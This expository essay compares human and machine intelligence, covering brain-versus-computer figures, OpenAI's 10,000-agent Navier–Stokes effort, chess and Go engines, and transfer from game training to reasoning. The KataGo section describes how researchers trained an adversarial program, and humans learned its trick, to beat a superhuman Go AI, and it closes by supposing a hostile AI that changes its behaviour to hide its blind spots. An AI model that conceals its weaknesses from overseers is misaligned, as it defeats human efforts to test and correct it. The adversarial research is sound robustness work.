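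The third limit is on communication. People cannot copy their experience directly into another brain, so they rely on speech, writing, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals. Griffiths remarked that being killed might not be so bad for a system that could transfer its experience to another copy of itself. Since computers can copy a trained model exactly, Griffiths expected that AI systems might not need language or teaching at all.

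Machines have so far only partly escaped the human limit on communication. Copying a model passes on what it learned in training, but when an agent works something out during a task, other agents don't have it until it reaches them in a message. OpenAI's agents ran on the same model, yet they sent each other 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Machines may one day have a more direct way to share what they work out.

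### Brains and computers in figures

The physical differences are much larger than the behavioural ones. The figures below for neurons and signals come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

| Property | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rate | up to about 200 firings per second | about 2 billion clock ticks per second |
| Signal speed | up to about 120 metres per second | up to 300 million metres per second |
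| Size | about 1.3 litres | as large as a building |
| Power | about 20 watts | about 700 watts for one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Working memory | four or five items | up to about a million tokens in some language models |
| Lifespan | about 80 years | no fixed limit |

A signal takes 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain along the fastest nerve fibres. Light in a vacuum travels 375 kilometres in that time. Real networks are slower, but a computer could still fill several buildings and have its parts communicate about as quickly as the two ends of a brain do.

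A baby's skull has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but this doesn't directly determine how large the brain can become, because a newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Energy may matter more. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, which is a disadvantage for an animal that may go hungry. Size alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain weighs more than five times as much as ours.

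The figures for working memory in humans and language models are hard to compare. One item in human working memory can be a whole familiar pattern, such as a common arrangement of chess pieces. The text a language model can take in at once is also more like a book open in front of a person than like what the person is holding in mind.

### Clock speed and thinking speed

Dividing 2 billion by 200 gives 10 million, and it is tempting to conclude that an electronic mind would think ten million times faster than a person. But one clock tick completes only a tiny step of a calculation, and a thought may take an enormous number of steps. The brain makes up for its slow parts by having some 86 billion neurons that work at the same time. A fairer comparison is between the total amounts of processing, which is how Bostrom compared brains with computers in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*

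The measured speed advantage of current AI agents is much smaller. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares agents with skilled professionals on the same tasks, mostly in software. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. They write code faster than people, but much of the gain comes from taking fewer steps, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact times, which vary greatly with the company running the model and how the agent is set up.

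Even "several times" may overstate the agent's advantage over an expert at work, because METR's professionals were new to each task and someone who already knew the code would presumably finish sooner. The figure also leaves out tasks that the agent failed.

OpenAI's figures for Navier–Stokes allow another estimate. Its agents produced about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 of them worked for the full 88 hours, the average speed of each was

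130,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens per second

At about 41 tokens per second, an agent produced about 31 words per second, since a token is about three-quarters of an English word. In the time it took to produce one token, a 2-gigahertz processor would tick about 49 million times and a neuron could fire about five times. The processor's clock is therefore about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, but the agent produced words only about twelve times faster than people ordinarily speak.

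Words are only a rough measure of thought, and no single ratio of machine to human speed would hold for every task. Dresp-Langley (2021), in *On Information Processing Limitations In Humans and Machines*, notes that people respond more slowly when they have more information to process. A cheap computer is millions of times faster than a person at long division.

### Which parts of expertise more computing would improve

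In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) uses research on human experts to ask what a machine could do better. According to this research, expertise consists mainly of a large store of learned patterns and the ability to use them in mental simulations.

Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a fire crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He later realised that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. He had compared the scene with the typical fires he knew without noticing.

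Experts have to simulate unfamiliar situations. Klein found that people's simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. In one example, a professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories.

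More computing power would help most obviously with simulation. A machine could add the government's caution as a fourth cause, and then hundreds more. As Sotala points out, computer models already handle thousands of variables, though combining very different kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take much more memory and computing power. It would also take better software. Adding memory chips to a computer that was simulating a brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory, which may depend on how well a brain separates relevant from irrelevant information.

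Computing power helps less with building up an expert's store of patterns, because learning patterns requires feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become skilled with experience, but experienced parole officers and intelligence analysts are often not much better than beginners. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an analyst may never learn whether a report was right, and thinking faster would not change that.

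Sotala answers that records can also provide feedback. Chess players improve by guessing the next move in a grandmaster's game and then checking it, and a machine could do the same with recorded conversations or scientific papers. This idea was a good one, since language models learn largely by predicting the next token of existing text. The method works only where someone has recorded what happened next. Some fields, such as physics, would probably still need new experiments.

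### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The most striking advantage of software is that one good worker can quickly be copied thousands of times. A group of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations can break down, so that a smoothly moving fluid reaches infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI reports that the successful group ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof that an AI model had yet produced.

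10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 / 2,000 hours in a working year = 440 working years

This figure is probably an upper bound, because there may not have been 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes from the beginning. Nearly 100 agents produced the solution without viscosity in about 50 hours, and OpenAI moved agents over from other problems after it saw that solution. The unit is also somewhat arbitrary. If we count words instead of hours, the same work equals more than 5,000 working years of continuous talking.

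Neither figure means that the agents did what one mathematician would do in that time. Much of their effort must have been duplicated, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. OpenAI tried to reduce this duplication by encouraging groups to take different approaches, and by asking some to prove that the flow stays smooth and others that it can break down. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* points out that of the 130 billion tokens, only one written proof and one computer-checkable version remain. A mathematician also discards most attempts, but one who had worked for 440 years would remember why each failed.

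Coordination takes effort as well. The 2.7 million messages averaged about three per agent per hour, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take a person 7,500 hours. Agents could write only to others in their own group, so OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas and pass them on. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this to a bumblebee carrying pollen between the groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

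Members of a human team often have to learn the same things separately. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament that scored predictions from 0 for perfect to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. After a year, people in teams scored 0.05 to 0.10 better than people with similar training who worked alone. Sotala suspects the teams would have gained more if their members had not each had to read much of the same material. AI agents that run on the same model share what it learned in training, but they also have to read each other's new results.

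The biggest reduction comes from steps that have to happen in order. Nobody can use a lemma before somebody has thought of it. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in order and N workers divide the rest perfectly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

The table applies this to 10,000 agents working for 88 hours.

| Share of work that must happen in order | Speed-up over one agent | Equivalent working years of one agent |
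|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 440 |
| 0.1% | 909 | 40 |
| 1% | 99 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.4 |

If only 1% of the work has to happen in order, the apparent 440 years shrinks to about 4.4. Nobody has measured this share for Navier–Stokes, so the true equivalent could be anywhere in the table. METR makes a similar distinction when it measures task length. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up.

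Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent about a year on an approach that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had devised. In August, with help from AI, Buckmaster and Alpöge used it to show that the equations without viscosity can break down. By comparison, OpenAI's agents solved the harder problem in under four days.

A dispute over credit complicates the comparison. Willison (2026) explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI began after hearing rumours of a breakthrough, and that Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work. It thinks anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. If such data did help, the agents' total should include part of the mathematicians'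 year.

Running many copies of a model also costs money. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. The hourly rate is cheap compared with a mathematician's time, but few mathematicians could raise $6.5 million for one problem.

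### What people still do better

People learn from far less data than machines do. Children speak fluently after a few years, having heard far fewer than 400 billion words. Griffiths notes that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had several human lifetimes of simulated play, so it learned much less from each game than Lee did. But it learned about twenty times faster in calendar time, since Sotala puts its training at about a year in total, while Lee had been a professional since 1995.

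Griffiths suggests that evolution gave people something like pre-training, by selecting for brains that easily learn the right kinds of things. A fair count of the data humans learn from would have to include this, but nobody knows how to convert a million years of selection into tokens.

Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests performance in unfamiliar environments, suggest that trained machines have recently become much better at learning new things quickly. The human advantage therefore now seems to lie mostly in how little data a person needs from birth to become educated, and less in how quickly an educated person can solve a new puzzle.

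People also keep learning on the job. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after release, so an agent has to rely on notes and the text it is given. METR warns that the human completion times it reports for its tasks are closer to those of a new employee than of someone who knows the project, because most real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

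This gap may be closing too. OpenAI was still training its model during the Navier–Stokes effort and switched the agents to an improved version partway through. That update was fast, but it still came from the developer, who improves the model for everyone, whereas an experienced nurse learns from particular patients and colleagues every day without anyone organising it.

A human brain also has to run a body. Griffiths describes a person, from an engineer's point of view, as a self-contained system that carries its own power supply, finds its own energy and makes precise movements, in real time and across a wide range of tasks. Engineers usually avoid having to do all of this at once. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they can't cook or change a bandage. Lacking a body matters little for proving theorems and a great deal for nursing, though a machine can use human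 bodies by giving people instructions.

### Whether the brain is near an optimum

Many people infer from the brain's physical limits that it must be far from the best possible mind. Sotala lists several limits unrelated to how useful intelligence is, including the size of the birth canal, the supply of energy and the speed of nerve signals. Wiring also takes up a growing share of the brain as it gains neurons, and the tiny channels that neurons use to fire are somewhat unreliable. Sotala argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of more intelligence ran out at exactly the level these limits allow.

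On the other side, the brain achieves a lot with little energy. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so the same energy would power about 370 brains to adulthood, and each of them would be more capable than GPT-3 in most respects. But a trained model can be copied, so OpenAI had to train GPT-3 only once, and with more than 370 copies in use, the training energy per copy was less than a brain uses in its first twenty years.

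Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If the brain's roughly 10^14 connections each pass on about one signal per second, each signal uses 2 × 10^−13 joules, some 70 million times the minimum. The AI writer Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that this comparison overstates the room for improvement, because a signal between neurons does more than erase a bit. It also has to be reliable and travel along a fibre, which takes energy along the whole length. Cannell concluded that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency.

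Cannell could be right about this even if much better minds are possible. A bicycle is one of the most energy-efficient vehicles, but a lorry can carry more. If the brain is nearly the best mind that anyone could build with 20 watts, we can infer little from that about what someone could build with 20 million. If Cannell is right, a much more capable machine may need a lot more power, which would limit how many copies anyone could run.

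The brain's physical limits do not by themselves show that a machine without them would think better, because removing a limit improves a mind only if that limit was holding it back. More working memory would probably help a person simulating an economy, but faster neurons would not help an intelligence analyst who never finds out what really happened. Some limits may even have helped us, since on Griffiths's account people learn quickly from few examples because their limits required it.

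The physical comparison therefore supports Bostrom's speed and collective superintelligence better than his quality superintelligence.

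## How machines became superhuman at chess and Go, and where they still fail

Chess and Go programs have been far ahead of every human for years, so they help show which of a machine's advantages matter. Chess computers first overtook people mainly through speed, by examining vastly more positions. Later programs also became better at judging a position, which is closer to Bostrom's idea of quality. They still misjudge some positions that an ordinary player understands.

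### From Deep Blue to today's engines

Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on search. Like the early chess programs, it tried sequences of moves to a certain depth and scored the positions at the end. Its developers wrote the scoring rules by hand, giving credit for things like extra pieces and a safe king. The program worked backwards from the scores, assuming each side would choose its best move. If one move let the opponent win a pawn and another kept the position at least even, it played the second. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions per second.

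This method worked badly in Go because the game has many more legal moves and nobody managed to write good scoring rules for it. AlphaGo used neural networks instead. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games, then improved by playing against versions of itself (self-play). In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

AlphaZero (2017) did without the human games. Its network starts with random settings. For any position, it produces a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search uses both to decide which lines to examine further. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give the error that training reduces:

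error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a), over all legal moves a

Here z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, p(a) is the probability the network gives move a before the search, and π(a) is the probability the search gives it. If the network predicted 0.8 and the game ended in a loss, the first term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. A prediction of −0.8 would have made it 0.04. The second term pulls the network's probabilities towards those from the search.

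AlphaZero's search usually finds better moves than its network would choose alone, so the network can improve by learning from the search. Zahavy and colleagues estimate that the full program is about 1,000 Elo points stronger than the network alone, which means the network would score only about three points in a thousand games against it.

AlphaZero needed less than 24 hours of training, on many processors at once, to overtake Stockfish, then the leading engine. It lost only 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* The version it played, Stockfish 8, still used hand-written scoring rules, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so it must have won by evaluating positions better. It rediscovered openings that people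 had played for centuries and found no shortcut to winning, though grandmasters have since learned some new ideas from it.

The leading engines now combine the two approaches. Stockfish added a neural network in version 12, and in 2024 its developers removed the last of the hand-written scoring rules. The engine still relies on fast search, but the network in version 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Chess engines are still improving almost thirty years after Deep Blue. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, enough to score about 56% against it.

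### Whether learning from people sets a ceiling

AlphaZero learned without human examples, but language models start by imitating people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform all of them. Its networks were trained to continue written records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. The records contained only moves and results, not the rules. One network learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. The first two outplayed everyone they had learned from, reaching ratings of about 1450 and 1500, but the third did not surpass the best players in its training data.

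The explanation is that many players' errors can cancel out. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly between six different mistakes. A program that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. But its users can lower its "temperature", T, a setting that controls how strongly it favours the likeliest moves:

new share of a move = share^(1/T) / sum of share^(1/T) over all moves

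At T = 0.5, the formula squares each share. The best move gets 0.16 and the six mistakes get 0.01 each, so the program plays the best move 0.16/0.22 = 73% of the time. Near T = 0, it plays the best move every time, in effect letting the players vote on each move. Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting, a program cannot beat its best teacher without lowering the temperature.

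Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature makes the program repeat it every time. The third network may have failed to outplay the players it learned from because their moves varied less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't account for the difference between 1500 and 2000 players.

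Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used invented facts to study this and two other ways a model can surpass its teachers. When 100 simulated experts each had 20% of the facts right but made different errors, a model trained on their writing got over 80% right. A model can also learn from the right expert on each subject. When each expert knew 1% of the facts and wrote mostly about those, a model trained on enough experts came close to a perfect score.

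Questions that required combining two facts, with no single expert knowing both, were harder. The model got 34% of them right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

So a machine that learns from people can surpass its best teacher, but it may still be limited to what its teachers collectively know and what follows from combining that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert, and Abreu and colleagues don't account for the discovery of new skills. The programs that overtook the best humans at chess and Go used search, self-play or both, which test a move by its consequences. Language models now usually also get some practice of this kind, through reinforcement learning.

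### A draw that Stockfish scores as a win

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side has a barrier that the stronger side cannot break. Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 puzzles, many of them fortresses, including this one with White to move:

- White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black has a king on a6, rooks on a4, a5 and b5, bishops on e5 and f4, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

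If a pawn is worth 1 point, a bishop 3 and a rook 5, Black is ahead by 26 points to 4, and Stockfish scores the position as winning for Black. But Black's own pieces block all three rooks. The only empty square next to the black king is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. Every black pawn has a piece or another pawn directly in front of it, so Black can move only the bishops.

Both bishops are on dark squares and can never leave them, so they cannot take White's pawns, which are all on light squares. Nor can they attack the white king if it stays on light squares by moving only diagonally. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw. White could still spoil the draw by taking a rook, which would let Black's other pieces out.

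A beginner can follow this argument, but Stockfish examines particular sequences of moves, and the fifty-move draw is a hundred single moves away. With one of the bishops gone, Stockfish correctly scores the position as a draw, although Black is still ahead by 23 points to 4. The barrier works the same way with one bishop or two, so the engine seems to misjudge the two-bishop position simply because Black has more material.

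AlphaZero solved fewer than 4% of the 53 puzzles. After Zahavy and colleagues let it practise by self-play from these positions, without showing it the solutions, it solved 96%. When it practised on one kind of locked position, it solved only about 12% of another kind. The puzzles were therefore hard for AlphaZero because they were unfamiliar, though such a program can learn to solve them.

Fortresses also occur in real games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game against Leela in which Stockfish evaluated its position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its evaluation stayed above +3, equivalent to a winning chance of over 99%, for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. The paper's own network, which uses no search, put the chance of a draw at 76%. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports a similar game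 from April 2025, in which Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress. Stockfish had evaluated the position as almost certainly won, but Leela held the draw, though Stockfish won the match.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* claims that Leela does no better than Stockfish on such positions. The post's main example has far more locked-up material than a normal game, so Leela may recognise fortresses that look like its training games and miss stranger ones. According to a commenter on the post, Stockfish's developers have left the weakness alone because they accept a change only if it passes a series of self-play games, and code for detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

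### How people learned to beat KataGo

A blind spot does much more harm when an opponent searches for it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an "adversary" program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict KataGo's replies.

In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before it loses the ring.

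The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. These results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of Elo ratings can predict all three.

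People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert amateur player, learned it from the adversary's games. Playing online without help from a computer, Pelrine then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several leading Go programs.

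KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched about 4,000 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training a new adversary against each defended program, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

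| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of finding attacks and training against them | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences clearly helped, since the original adversary had won 82% of its games even when the undefended KataGo searched a million positions per move. But a program that loses 42% of its games to such a weak player is still badly flawed. Tseng and colleagues found that defenders can block any one attack with few resources, but attackers can then find a variant that works. People hardly notice the difference between the variants and can defend against all of them.

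Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that always plays against itself may never face a strategy it wouldn't choose. ELF OpenGo, another program trained by self-play, often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

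### Chess on unfamiliar boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, studied unfamiliar positions more systematically. They trained a network to choose moves without search, using about 525 million positions, each labelled with Stockfish's top move. They left out positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens, then tested the network on boards unlike any it had seen.

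| Type of board | Legal moves | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97% | 30% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Invented boards with 3 to 15 white knights | 90% | 2% |

The network had evidently learned how the pieces move and could apply this to very strange boards. Its ability to choose good moves declined much more, although the figure for Chess960 is low partly because a starting position usually has several good moves.

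Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces and pawns. On Lichess, the network's rating was 1550 in ordinary chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde, where it was better than only 8% of players. But against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network fell from third place in ordinary chess to fifth in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human opponents also suffer when they can't use openings they have memorised, whereas Stockfish calculates as usual.

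This network was only about as good as an average Lichess player, so the test is weak evidence of how far a superhuman engine would decline. Search copes well with a new arrangement of pieces, but programmers have to build any new goal into the engine. Even the standard version of Stockfish cannot play Horde, because Black's aim in that variant is not checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version adapted for chess variants.

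### What a strong human adds to an engine

A human who can recognise a fortress might seem a useful partner for an engine, and for some years such partnerships worked well. Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer, and played one such match in 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and which engine to trust.

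At that time the best engines were only about as strong as the best humans, so a person had a reasonable chance of being right when the two disagreed. Engines have since gained many hundreds of Elo points. In a game at normal speed, even a grandmaster who overrules a modern engine will usually choose a worse move. A strong human can probably still help with long analysis of unusual positions, by noticing a fortress or choosing what to examine next. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games now end in draws, which leaves little room for a human to affect the result.

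Combining programs that play differently can also help. Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of AlphaZero players to play in different styles, and used the results of their searches to choose between them. The team solved more puzzles than the ordinary AlphaZero and was 50 Elo points stronger, enough to score about 57% against it.

### How much a blind spot is worth

An engine's blind spot helps a weaker player only if the relevant position arises. Suppose a grandmaster would score 1 point in 100 games against an engine. If a fortress that the engine misjudges appears in one game out of 200 and saves the grandmaster half a point each time, the expected score rises only to 1.25 points per 100 games. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* uses this kind of case to argue that an AI could defeat humanity while remaining worse than people at some tasks. Its author recalls only one position,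 outside specially composed ones, in which they calculated better than the engine.

KataGo's weakness was different because its opponents could create the position that exposed it in almost every game. A rating far above human level therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will beat people, and it is even weaker evidence that the system is safe to rely on. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could have dire consequences.

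But the people who beat KataGo had advantages they might not have against a hostile AI. They could study a fixed copy of the program, consult its network and lose as many games as they liked. Training the adversarial program took about 2,200 GPU-days, spread over many chips. If people could not obtain a copy of the system, or if it changed its behavior after the first successful attack, its blind spots would be much harder to find and exploit.

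## Whether skill in one domain carries over to others

The chess program Stockfish has played far better than any human for years, but it cannot write a sentence or plan a journey. Its skill shows no transfer, the term for improvement in one domain that comes from training in another. Psychologists call transfer near when the two domains are similar, such as chess and draughts, and far when they have little in common, such as chess and reading. Machines are improving fastest at tasks such as mathematics and programming, so forecasts of their abilities in other domains depend heavily on how much transfer to expect.

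### Why people expected a chess champion to be intelligent

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell predicted the same year that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter expected that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He imagined such a program declining a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess.

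The expectation was reasonable at the time. Chess seemed to need planning and judgement, and people who had these abilities used them for many other things. There are also far too many possible games for a computer to check them all (about 10^120, as estimated by the mathematician Claude Shannon), so Newell, Shaw and Simon thought a good program would have to pick out a few promising moves, as people do. Whatever enabled it to do that might well be useful elsewhere.

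But a machine can beat a human without searching the whole game. Deep Blue searched only a small part of it, though far more than a person could. No person can play that way, so a person who plays well must be using abilities that presumably serve other purposes too. A machine that plays equally well may be using a method that people can't. Good performance is evidence of general ability only if there is no narrower way to achieve it, and in 1958 nobody could have known whether there was.

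### Chess and intelligence in people

Even in people, chess skill and intelligence are less closely linked than many assume. Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 19 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and mental ability. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for:

0.24² ≈ 0.06

Mental ability accounts for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. Numerical ability had the strongest correlation, at 0.35, which accounts for 12%. Among adults and players with official ratings, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.14, or 1–2% of the differences. They may be this low partly because people who find chess hard tend to give up before they earn a rating, and a correlation usually shrinks when the people left are more alike.

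We can't tell from the correlation whether intelligence helps people learn chess or chess makes them more intelligent. Only the second would be transfer from chess. In 2016, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. On tests of school subjects and general ability, the children who had lessons improved more than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which would be about five points on an IQ scale.

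However, hardly any of these studies gave the comparison group a new activity, so the gain could have come from extra attention or excitement. In a later review, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies showed smaller effects, and that the effect almost vanished when the comparison group also did something new. In a trial in 100 English primary schools, pupils who had taken chess lessons were no better at mathematics a year later than pupils who had not.

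Research on memory suggests a reason. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Much of a master's skill evidently comes from knowing patterns of chess pieces, which doesn't help with algebra. General ability seems to help people a little in learning chess, but learning chess seems to add almost nothing to general ability, so Hofstadter's inference would have been risky even for people.

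### From games to mathematics and logic

A chess engine's network can only turn positions into moves or scores. A language model can write out its reasoning before it moves, using the same network and much the same words as it would for a mathematics problem. So if practice at a game changes how the model reasons, the change may show up in other tasks.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models through self-play on three small games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a three-card deck. The models were rewarded only for winning. Afterwards they took eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of a model with 8 billion rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. The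 smaller model reached 43.4% after practising only poker.

In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses two chips by calling and one by folding. To see that folding is better, the model has to separate the cases, work out what each is worth and compare them. Liu and colleagues used another model to look for these steps in the model's written reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions to mathematics problems. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for them.

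Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same games and a 4-billion-parameter model, but tried to reward the kind of reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. A judge model, GPT-4, rated each game record, and the training used the formula

credit = (result − usual result) × abstraction + 0.2 × progress

The abstraction score runs from 0 to 1. It is high for reasoning such as "list the cases and compare their expected values" and low for "king beats queen". The progress score runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens from turn to turn. A win with an abstraction score of 0 earns no credit for the result.

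The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so each gain is about three more correct answers. Its score on a programming test rose by ten points.

Results on single tests like these are unreliable, and the average over eight tests is better evidence. The SPIRAL paper reported that scores on a test from another competition, the AMC, rose from 42% to 62% after training. When Feng and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model's AMC score fell from 50% to 45%.

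Training on chess itself produced more uneven results. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on discussions of chess and on reasoning from games between language models. They then used reinforcement learning, with Stockfish scoring the model's moves. They also tested the model on logic puzzles that use clues to establish who lives in each house, what job they have and which phone they use. Its score rose from 25.9% to 48.0% overall, and from 12% to 55% on medium-sized puzzles.

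Its scores barely changed in mathematics (18.6% to 19.3%) and on two programming tests (25.2% both times, and 41.3% to 39.8%). This makes sense if the useful habit is to try a possibility, follow its consequences and drop it when something goes wrong, as a chess player does with moves and a puzzle solver does with names and houses.

One comparison suggests that the chess moves mattered less than the way of reasoning. Liu and colleagues gave some models reinforcement learning on mathematics instead of chess. Such a model scored 42.4% on the logic puzzles if it had first studied written reasoning about chess, and 28.0% if it had not. So most of the gain was possible without reinforcement learning on chess.

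### Near and far transfer

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of near and far transfer. They had a 32-billion-parameter model play 29 families of simple games against itself, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate its reasoning and moves. They trained other copies of the smaller model on the larger model's solutions to ordinary problems, or on game data without the reasoning. The table gives average scores in per cent.

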